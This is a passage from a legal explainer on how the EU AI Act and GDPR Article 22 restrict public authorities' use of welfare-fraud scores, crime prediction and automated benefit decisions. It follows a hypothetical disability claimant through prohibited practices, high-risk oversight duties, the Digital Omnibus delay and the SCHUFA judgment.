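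The agency cannot avoid the ban by building the tool itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat an authority that develops and deploys its own fraud score as putting a system into service. "Use" also includes misuse, so if staff turned a general-purpose chatbot into a rating system for residents, the agency could be in breach even if the supplier's terms forbade it. The agency is responsible as the deployer, not the caseworkers who follow its procedures.

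Legislators assessed the risks themselves rather than leaving others to do so case by case, which *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as a top-down approach. An agency cannot justify a banned practice by showing that the model is accurate or that trained staff supervise it. But some of the bans contain words such as "unjustified" and "disproportionate", which require case-by-case judgement. The Commission's non-binding guidelines give examples to help with that judgement. The Commission also favours reading the bans narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

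### Is a welfare-fraud score social scoring?

Suppose a benefits agency's model gives every disability claimant a fraud score between 0 and 1. Article 5(1)(c) applies only if the score meets each element of the ban.

The ban covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to a program that only executes fixed rules. The system must evaluate or classify people, and giving them a number, a ranking or a label is enough. It must do so "over a certain period of time", which the European Commission takes to mean that the data must span a period and not come from a single rating in one very specific context. The agency's model meets this condition because it draws on years of records.

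The score must also be based on social behaviour or on personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The Commission counts paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour, and income, health, address and family situation as personal characteristics. Both terms are so broad that almost any fraud score would meet this condition.

Next, the score must lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. Detrimental treatment involves some harm, but unfavourable treatment need not. The Commission's example is singling people out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. The claimant is therefore treated unfavourably under Article 5 as soon as the agency selects her for inspection because of her score, even if an official clears her the same afternoon.

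An ordinary, defensible fraud check would meet every element described so far. It becomes banned social scoring only if the agency also meets the last element, which it can do in either of two ways.

One banned use is to treat people badly in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud among recipients of household allowances from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. The same agency may calculate a fraud risk from lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. For the disability claimant, medical certificates and declared earnings would presumably be relevant, but using her posts about a weekend away would be much harder to justify.

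The other is to treat people in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to what they did. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a municipality that withdraws benefits from "less trustworthy" residents partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. This part of the ban could apply to the automatic stop even where all the data are relevant. If a high score reflects only two late certificates, asking a disabled person for a new certificate looks proportionate, but cutting off her whole income does not.

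The ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, and the ban also covers scores that officials combine with their own assessment. However, the Commission requires the AI-generated score to play "a sufficiently important role in the final decision". An agency could argue that its official read the whole file and gave the score little weight. That argument is plausible if the official would have opened the file anyway, but much weaker if the score determined which files the official opened, because the extra inspection is itself unfavourable treatment caused by the score.

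The hardest question is what counts as unrelated data. The Commission objects to data with "no apparent connection" to the assessment of fraud. If people without an internet connection did turn out to commit more fraud, the agency could call that fact relevant, but a correlation alone is hardly an apparent connection. The Commission also gives weight to national laws that specify which data an authority may use. A parliament can therefore make a fraud score legally safer by legislating for it, although that law must itself comply with EU law, including the rules against discrimination. If a supervisory authority investigates, the Commission expects the agency and its supplier to show that the practice is legitimate, so the claimant does not have to prove that it is not.

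### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that estimate how likely someone is to commit a crime when the estimate rests "solely" on profiling that person or on judging their personality and other characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, finances or movements. Recital 42 lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics. The ban exists because people should be judged on what they have actually done.

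In this ban, "solely" refers to the evidence behind a prediction, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. If a police force ranks residents by age, nationality, address and car, its predictions rest solely on profiles even if an officer reviews and signs each one, because the review adds no facts. Other elements can take a system outside the ban, but the Commission wants them to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so adding a token variable would not be enough.

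Article 5(1)(d) also expressly exempts AI systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, provided that this assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" that connect the person directly to a crime. The facts must therefore exist before the AI system is used. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying guns. An AI system may then combine number-plate records with local crime forecasts to help the investigators. A tax authority may not run everyone's returns through a model that picks out likely criminals by dual nationality or number of children, because no facts point to any of the taxpayers beforehand.

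A more doubtful example is a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial. The Commission accepts that the judge may use a risk tool trained on similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. Those factors look much like a profile. The tool falls outside the ban only because the judge's assessment is already based on facts, and Article 5 has no test for how much the score then influences the judge.

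The Commission's other examples show more clearly where it draws both lines. In this table, "outside" means only that Article 5 does not apply. Other laws may still forbid the practice, and many systems that are not banned are high-risk.

| Use by a public authority | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tax returns to inspect partly by taxpayers' social habits | Banned social scoring | Unrelated data |
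| Scoring jobseekers for state support partly on marital status or addiction | Banned social scoring | Unrelated data, unlike age and education |
| Taking children from "at risk" families after minor lapses such as traffic fines | Banned social scoring | Disproportionate treatment |
| Using records of behaviour in a refugee camp to decide on resettlement | Outside | Relevant data, if the authority follows EU migration law |
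| Rating a child's risk of future violence by the ratings of siblings and friends | Probably banned crime prediction | The rating depends on whom the child knows |
| Forecasting burglaries by district | Outside | The system assesses places and not people |
| Using an AI profile to help decide on a prisoner's early release | Outside | It supports an assessment of past offences and actual conduct |

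The ban can still apply to a forecast for a district if police add the district's score to the profile of someone who lives there, because the system is then assessing a person.

The crime-prediction ban may not protect the disability claimant. Benefit fraud can be a crime, but the Commission excludes predictions of administrative offences, such as irregularities in tax and public spending, from Article 5(1)(d). An agency therefore has a reason to call whatever its model predicts an "irregularity". That label is not conclusive, because the Court of Justice has its own concept of a criminal offence and also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. Still, the Commission would exempt an administrative check from the ban even if it produced evidence of a crime. For most welfare-fraud scores, the ban on social scoring is probably the more serious obstacle.

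### The other bans

Article 5 also forbids AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating or deceiving people, or by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation. It bans the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Emotion recognition is unlawful in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, so the benefits agency may not use it on its caseworkers. Using it on claimants would normally be high-risk but not banned. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes. In July 2026 the European Union added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These additions respond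 to "nudifier" apps and have little to do with administrative decisions.

### Military and national security uses

Under Article 2(3), none of these bans applies to an AI system used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that this exclusion remains in the amended Act. A government could build a social scoring system for its intelligence service without breaching Article 5, though its constitution and human rights treaties might still prohibit it.

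Whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, whatever body runs it. The Act exempts a private contractor that identifies faces in a crowd for an intelligence agency, but covers a police force that does so to catch a robber. If an army lends its system to the police for a week, the Act applies to that use. A product sold for both national security and policing must comply from the start. The Act also covers EU bodies such as Europol, the police agency, and Frontex, the border agency.

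The Court of Justice has limited "national security" to protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. The term does not include road safety or the administration of justice, and a benefits agency could hardly argue that disability fraud is a threat of that seriousness.

The largest gap is lethal force. Article 2(3) does not mention it, but it excludes military systems, including weapons that select and attack targets for an army, so the Act neither bans such weapons nor requires anyone to oversee them. Recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework. UNESCO's rule that life-and-death decisions should not generally be handed to AI systems covers these weapons, but it is voluntary. The Act does apply to law enforcement, but no ban in Article 5 mentions the use of force, so other law would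 have to stop a police drone that could fire by itself.

A smaller gap concerns Denmark, which has an opt-out from parts of EU justice policy. According to the European Commission, Denmark may decide not to apply some of the bans in full, including the ban on crime prediction by law enforcement.

### Dates, fines and enforcement

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the two new ones since 2 December 2026. Article 5 gives older systems no grace period. The high-risk rules will not apply for another year, so a fraud-scoring system that falls just outside the ban on social scoring does not yet have to meet them.

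A breach of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Public authorities may pay far less, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its own public bodies can be fined, if at all. The supplier of a banned scoring system could therefore face the full penalty while the agency that used it on claimants pays nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions and agencies up to €1.5 million.

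The practice is unlawful even if the body using it is immune from fines. Member states must also provide for other means of enforcement, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures. The claimant can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and that authority can also open a case on its own initiative.

National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2025. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement of Article 5, against public authorities or anyone else. The absence of announced cases after about six months was weak evidence that public authorities were obeying the bans, especially as many countries were still deciding who would enforce them. An Irish bill published in February 2026 divided enforcement among the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator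 and the data protection commission. It gave the data protection commission "certain parts" of the bans without specifying which, so a claimant could not tell from the bill who would handle a complaint about her fraud score.

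## Does the EU AI Act require a person to take high-risk decisions?

The AI Act does not generally require a person to take high-risk decisions. It requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and a public authority can meet this requirement without having an official take each decision. A few special rules, mainly on biometric identification, go further.

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, the disability claimant's agency buys a new AI system. Instead of only flagging claims, the system compares each one with medical and tax records, then grants, cuts or refuses the benefit itself. The data are relevant and the agency's response is proportionate, so the ban on social scoring does not cover it.

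### Which public uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas. Mir points out that most of them affect only or mainly public authorities.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and water supply |
| Education | Admissions, marking, detecting forbidden behaviour in tests |
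| Employment | Recruiting and managing workers |
| Essential services | Granting or withdrawing benefits, ranking emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating evidence, assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts |

The list is exhaustive. The European Commission can add or remove uses, but only within these eight areas.

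The new system falls under point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The European Commission counts sickness, disability, unemployment and housing benefits as essential, along with healthcare and childcare. It leaves out tax remission, which may help people financially but is not a benefit as such. Point 5(a) also covers a private contractor that handles claims for the agency.

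The verbs in point 5(a) suggest that a system may make the decision itself. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page of worked examples describes a system that checks an application against external databases and "generates a decision on the applicant's eligibility". The Commission classes this system as high-risk, as it does one that only recommends an outcome to a case handler.

However, classifying a system as high-risk does not authorise its use. Other EU or national law may still forbid it, so the agency must find its legal power to automate refusals outside Annex III.

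### How some tools leave the category

Under what the European Commission calls a filter in Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to the Commission, a system has no material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision, "whether human or automated". That phrase is further evidence that the Act's drafters expected some decisions to be automated.

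A provider can use the filter if its system meets any one of four conditions:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** A tool may sort applications by type or detect duplicates, but it may not rank documents as more or less useful to the case handler.
- **It improves the result of finished human work.** A tool may make an official's reasons clearer. If it proposes a materially different outcome, it is no longer improving the work.
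- **It detects patterns in past decisions.** An agency may look for inconsistencies among completed eligibility checks. Any change to an earlier assessment then needs a proper human review, which considers the original evidence as well as the tool's result.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** A tool may show a case handler the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case.

The filter can exempt a chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility. Those answers influence the decision, even though the case handler remains responsible for it.

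The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, so it cannot exempt the agency's new system, which evaluates the claimant's health and finances to decide her claim. This would still be true if the supplier added an official to approve the results.

Providers apply the filter themselves. The European Parliament wanted an authority to approve each exemption, but the final text requires only that the provider document its reasoning and register the system, as Mir explains. The Digital Omnibus on AI shortened the registration entry. National authorities can still ask to see the reasoning, but by then the tool may have been in use for years. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, criticised the filter in 2024.

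The filter exempts the chatbot that reports an applicant's age partly because the case handler must review its information, so the decision does not rest solely on its output. The system that refuses claims by itself cannot be exempted, yet none of the duties that then apply to it expressly requires the same review. The Act treats those duties as the safeguard for the riskier system, but whether they are a good substitute for review depends on what they contain.

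### What the designer must build in

The oversight that Article 14 requires must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

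Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system safely.

The power in point (d) is the most important for the claimant. An overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The supplier must therefore provide a way to change the result in one claimant's case while the other claims continue, so a switch that turns off the whole system is not enough.

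But Article 14(4) lists only what an overseer must be able to do. The overseer must be able to reverse the refusal, but the article does not require anyone to read her file before the refusal goes out. The word "reverse" can even apply to a decision that has already taken effect. The provision on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform decisions "to be taken by natural persons", which implies that other high-risk systems do not leave the decision to a person. It also requires only awareness of the bias, which does not guarantee that an overseer will resist it.

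The Act calls for more human involvement in some high-risk decisions than in others. Under Article 14(5), a deployer generally may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Recital 61 states that judicial decision-making should remain a human activity. These passages would add much less if Article 14 already required a person to take every high-risk decision.

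### What the agency must do before it starts

The claimant's agency bought a finished product, so it is the deployer. If it had commissioned a custom system, it would usually have become the provider. Mir considers this important because the agency would then have to meet the design duties itself instead of leaving them to its contractor.

As a public authority, the agency must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the system. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups this will affect, and what harm could result. It must also set out how people will oversee the system and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

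Under Article 27, an agency that plans to have two people oversee 50,000 automated decisions a year will have to put that in writing, which could reveal an arrangement that might otherwise remain hidden. But the article does not set a level of risk at which the agency must abandon the plan, and it does not require the agency to consult disabled people. Parliament had proposed a six-week consultation with the competent authorities and representatives of affected groups, but Mir notes that the final text omits it.

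The Digital Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. The agency may now refer to its data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it covers the same points. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, must provide a questionnaire template. These changes reduce duplicated work, but they also make it easier to treat the assessment as a form to fill in. For example, a data protection assessment might describe the claimant's medical records well but contain little about what happens to her if the benefit stops.

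The agency must also register its use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment's conclusions. If the provider has not registered the system, the agency may not use it. Anyone can consult the entry for a benefits system, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control.

Under Article 26(2), overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employee who sees an obvious mistake but needs a director's approval to correct it arguably lacks authority, and one responsible for a thousand decisions a day probably lacks support. However, the article sets no ratio of overseers to cases, and Article 26(3) leaves the agency free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

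The Digital Omnibus relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The new Article 4 requires organisations to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but not to guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. Article 26(2) still requires competent overseers, so the agency could not use Article 4 to justify giving that role to an untrained person.

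### What the agency must do while the system is deciding

The agency must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. It must also ensure that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Suppose staff notice that the system refuses nearly everyone with one rare illness. Suspending it would protect later claimants. Article 26 does not require the agency to reopen earlier refusals, although national law may.

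The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if other law or the system's purpose requires it. If the agency keeps them for only six months and the claimant's benefits appeal reaches a tribunal after ten, the record of how the system handled her claim may be gone.

Article 26(11) is the clearest sign that the Act accepts automated decisions. It requires deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people to inform those people that the system is being used. The legislature would hardly have required this notice for systems that make decisions if the Act prohibited them. The European Commission's summary of the article mentions only "AI-assisted decisions", but the Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

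The claimant should therefore learn that an AI system is being used to handle her claim. Article 26(11) does not specify what else the notice must contain, but Mir finds the details in recital 93: the system's purpose, the kind of decisions it makes or supports, and the right to an explanation.

### What the claimant can do after a refusal

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Losing a disability benefit easily qualifies, and the agency that withdrew it must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

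A letter saying "the system assessed your claim as ineligible" would not be enough, because it leaves out the main elements of the decision. A useful explanation would tell the claimant that the system decided her claim without a case handler and treated her part-time earnings as proof that she could work. She could then show that the earnings were a single late payment from an old job. A 2026 paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively.

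Mir goes further and argues that the agency must explain without being asked. Mir points out that Parliament had proposed a right to "request" an explanation, whereas the final text grants a right to "obtain" one. This is weak support, because the GDPR also gives people a right to "obtain" access to their data, and they normally use it by asking. Mir argues more convincingly that public authorities generally have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, so an agency that relies on an AI system should describe the system's role in the reasons it must already give the claimant.

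He also infers that the Act bars authorities from using high-risk systems that nobody can explain, or at least limits their use. This would be a significant restriction, because the European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a result. A supplier might reply that an authority can describe the system's role and the main factors without reconstructing every calculation. Article 86 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be.

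The right under Article 86 has exceptions. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, lists restrictions under EU or national law. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the GDPR. The overlap may matter less to the claimant because Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it would still help her if an official had signed the refusal.

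Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. A disability charity could complain about the agency's system even if it had never received a benefit. Mir explains that the procedure exists to control AI systems, not to protect the individual complainant. The authority might find that the overseers lacked training and order the agency to correct this, but the claimant would need an ordinary appeal to get her money back.

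The supplier and the agency may have met every one of these duties although no official read her claim before the system refused it.

### Could Article 14 still require a human decision?

A lawyer for a disabled person whose only income depends on such a system could argue that the Act does require a person to decide. Oversight must be effective, protect fundamental rights and match the risk. The lawyer might contend that, with so much at stake, the only proportionate measure is for an official to examine each refusal before it takes effect. An official can't choose to override an output "in any particular situation" without knowing that the situation exists.

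The agency has the better answer to the general question. Annex III covers systems that grant and revoke benefits, and Article 26(11) mentions systems that make decisions. Article 14 lists powers that overseers must have but does not specify when they should use them. If the legislature had wanted an official to approve every refusal, it could have written that requirement, as it wrote one for biometric identification.

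The lawyer's argument is more convincing about the quality of oversight. Two employees who see only monthly averages cannot meaningfully override an individual refusal. An agency could instead send unusual cases, or all proposed refusals, to an official and let the system grant the straightforward claims. Article 14 may well require something like this for a system with severe effects, but the requirement would depend on each system's risks, and a parking permit system might need far less.

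Mir's analysis helps explain why the Act takes this approach. The Act's main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, and its methods come from product safety law. Technical standards spell out the requirements, most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance, and authorities supervise the products afterwards. These methods are better suited to checking whether a system works safely than to deciding who may exercise public power.

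The Act therefore leaves much of administrative law untouched. Mir's list of open issues includes the legal basis an authority needs for automated decisions, the use of AI where a statute gives officials discretion, and human review before a case goes to court. The EU could have regulated these matters for its own institutions under Article 298 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but it did not. Mir doubts that the EU had the power to go much further for national authorities.

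He nevertheless regards the Act as a considerable step forward, because it addresses many of the problems that scholars had raised about automated administrative decisions, including poor data, opacity and the need for human oversight. He also welcomes that the duties apply to both full and partial automation, because the test is whether the system materially influences the decision. If a rule applied only when no human took part, an authority could escape it by having an official sign the decision. The test also makes it unnecessary to settle the legal nature of the authority's action, so the duties apply both when an agency formally refuses a benefit and when an emergency service does not send an ambulance.

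System-level oversight can leave individuals with wrong decisions. Suppose the agency's system is right in 98% of cases, which might satisfy everyone who checks the product. If it decides 50,000 claims a year, it still gets 1,000 wrong. System-level oversight is a good way to find out whether those errors fall mostly on people with one illness, which a case handler with a single file could not see. But somebody has to look at a claimant's own case to notice that her certificate is in the wrong folder.

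Member states can require a person to take these decisions. According to Mir, they may forbid their authorities to fully automate certain decisions, ban AI where officials have discretion, or demand more detailed explanations. They may also extend the Act's duties to public systems that are not high-risk. Without such a law, the oversight duty does not apply to those systems, because the final Act left out Parliament's proposed general principles, which included human agency and oversight and would have covered all AI systems.

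### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Accounts of the adoption of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* differ because the procedure had several steps. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) refers to June 2026, when the European Parliament approved the regulation. The Official Journal version (European Union, 2026) records Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June. The act is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The wording did not change after Parliament's vote because the two institutions had already agreed on it (European Parliament, 2026).

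Authorities that already use high-risk systems have longer to comply, until 2 August 2030. That deadline is unchanged from the original Act, but the amended Article 111(2) moves the cut-off for what counts as an older system.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New type of Annex III system, first in service from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older system for public authorities, design unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
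| Older system whose design changes significantly after the cut-off | From the change |
| Older system for private companies only, design unchanged | No fixed date |
| Older AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and justice | By 31 December 2030 |

The cut-off used to be 2 August 2026. Now a benefits agency can introduce a system in November 2027 and operate it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Under Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation, if a supplier lawfully sold or installed one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model share the grace period as long as the design stays the same. The claimant's agency could buy its system in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply if another authority had installed an identical one in 2027.

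Writing about the original timetable, Mir called the long period debatable and suggested that legislators wanted authorities to recover the money they had already invested. He also noted that the rules were stricter for the public sector, because private users of unchanged systems have no final deadline. That is true, but benefit claimants cannot switch to a competitor, as many customers of private companies can.

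It is less clear when the two individual rights start to apply. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27. The individual rights are in Chapter IX, in Articles 85 and 86, so they still apply from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from the Sozialministerium, Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that date for the right to an explanation, but the manual predates the Omnibus.

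A claimant who asks for an explanation under Article 86 today may still fail, because the article concerns high-risk systems and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. For an older system, the agency could also argue that Article 111(2) suspends the whole Regulation, apart from the bans, until the system's design changes or the 2030 deadline arrives. The claimant could answer that the legislature postponed three named sections but not Article 86. The agency's position looks stronger, although the Omnibus does not address the conflict directly. This difficulty does not affect a complaint under Article 85 about a banned practice.

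### Was the delay justified?

The official reason for the postponement was that the supporting rules were late. European standards bodies are supposed to turn broad requirements, such as "effectively overseen", into technical specifications. If a provider follows the finished standards, its system is presumed to comply. In July 2026 EU lawmakers said that both the standards and the national supervisory arrangements were delayed, and concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification. The Omnibus fixes the new date, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing. The Commission may adopt common specifications as a fallback.

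The Commission's guidance on the high-risk categories was late too. The Act required it by February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, in May 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, noted that industry received the guidance it had been asking for in the same week that the deadlines moved. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of 2026.

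Supporters present the Omnibus as more than a delay. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from a transport technology partnership, calls the result "more proportionate and innovation-friendly". Raposo disagrees. She considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, but describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. EDRi had objected from the opposite side in 2024, criticising the even longer grace period for the EU's large databases.

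The case for delay is strongest for providers, since one that designs an override in 2026 might have to rebuild it after reading the standard in 2027. Some of the agency's duties also depend on the provider, because overseers need instructions and a system they can override. But the Omnibus postponed the deployers' duties together, including several that need no technical standard. For example, an agency can already tell a claimant that an AI system is deciding her claim, though the AI Act does not require this until the duty applies.

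## When does EU data protection law forbid a fully automated decision?

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has forbidden authorities from making decisions with serious effects on a person solely by automated means, unless one of three exceptions applies. For a public authority, the relevant exception is nearly always that a statute authorises the decision. A benefits agency may therefore refuse claims without an official taking part if parliament has passed a suitable statute, but generally not otherwise.

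### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that are based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency whose scores it concerned. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 sets three conditions and applies only if a case meets all of them.

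The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The CJEU reads it broadly, partly because under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". Sending a formal letter of refusal counts as a decision, and so does stopping the disability claimant's payment without sending her a letter.

The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, which need not involve AI, so the agency's short rule about medical certificates can count. Article 22 does not require the processing to evaluate anything about the person. The agency could object that recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and that checking the date on a certificate does not do this, but a recital is a weak basis for adding a requirement to the article.

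Finally, the effects must be serious. Refusing, reducing or stopping a benefit has legal effects, because it changes what the state owes the claimant. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as another example of a decision that Article 22 covers. Selecting the claimant for an inspection is harder to classify. A request for a new certificate probably does not affect her seriously enough, but suspending her payments until the inspection is over would.

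The wording of Article 22 is not limited to unfavourable decisions. Granting a benefit also has legal effects, so an agency that automates only its approvals still needs an exception, even though successful claimants are unlikely to complain.

### A ban that nobody has to invoke

The word "right" in Article 22 allowed two readings. It could mean that people may object to an automated decision, in which case an agency could automate every claim and involve an official only when someone objected. Or it could mean that an agency may not make such decisions at all unless an exception applies.

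The CJEU chose the stricter reading, that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which an authority can breach even if nobody invokes it. The court gave little argument for this beyond agreeing with the Advocate General, its independent adviser, but the structure of the article supports it. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and it would be odd to require consent to something that was lawful until the person objected.

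Article 22 restricts the agency far more as a prohibition than it would as a right to object. Suppose the agency's software refuses 5,000 claims in a year and 50 claimants object. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the agency would have to deal with only those 50 cases. Because it is a prohibition, all 5,000 refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies.

### Why public authorities need a statute

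Article 22(2) allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The claimant has no contract with the agency, because her entitlement comes from legislation. Consent is not much more useful to the agency. Recital 43 of the GDPR says consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as an example. Someone who depends on the agency for her income can hardly refuse its request. Consent might work if the agency offered a human decision that was just as fast and carried no disadvantage, but then it would have to keep enough officials to make those decisions.

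The remaining exception is authorisation by law, under Article 22(2)(b). Recital 71 mentions monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a legislature may allow automated decisions, so a parliament could in principle authorise the agency's fraud model. The recital also requires the law to authorise the decision-making "expressly". A general power to process claims electronically is therefore a doubtful basis, since a legislature can permit electronic files without intending to remove officials from the decision.

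A court may examine such a law closely. In SCHUFA, the administrative court in Wiesbaden seriously doubted whether German legislation regulating the *use* of credit scores also authorised a credit agency to *produce* them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The CJEU held that even when a law expressly authorises an automated decision, the processing must comply with the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and the rule that an authority may use only the data it needs. The processing must also have a lawful basis under Article 6. Here legislatures have more freedom with public bodies than with credit agencies, because the GDPR lets them add detailed rules for processing that a legal obligation or a public task requires, but not for processing based on a contract, consent or a company's legitimate interests. Member states have used this freedom in very different ways.

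The EU's own institutions follow a parallel rule, Article 24 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. Under this rule's exception for decisions authorised by law, only EU law can give the authorisation. A national statute therefore could not allow the European Commission to have software reject job applicants without human involvement.

### The safeguards, and the stricter rule for health data

When an authority or company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only that the law lay down "suitable measures". A government might conclude that its statute need not provide for human intervention.

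The CJEU rejected that argument. Drawing on recital 71, it held that the law must give people the same three rights in these cases. The law must also require the authority to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccuracies, secure the data and prevent discrimination. A parliament that authorises automatic refusals must therefore still let the disability claimant put her case to a person.

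But she has to ask for this safeguard, and her payment may already have stopped by the time she does. The safeguard is similar to UNESCO's paragraph 38, under which a member of staff can correct a decision. It does not guarantee that a human decides before the harm occurs, whereas paragraph 26 arguably does. A legislature could provide more protection by suspending the refusal until an official has answered her.

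Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. An automated decision may use such data only if the person has explicitly consented or if a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. That law must be proportionate and contain specific measures to protect people's rights.

This rule is a serious obstacle for the agency, because it cannot assess a disability claim without health data. A statute that would be sufficient for automating parking permits may not be sufficient for disability claims. If a fraud model uses nationality, that is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but a court may still find that it reveals ethnic origin or leads to discrimination.

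Recital 71 also states that fully automated decisions should not concern a child. Article 22 does not repeat this, so the recital does not create a separate ban, but it gives a court a reason to be suspicious of a statute that lets software decide on child benefits or school places.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

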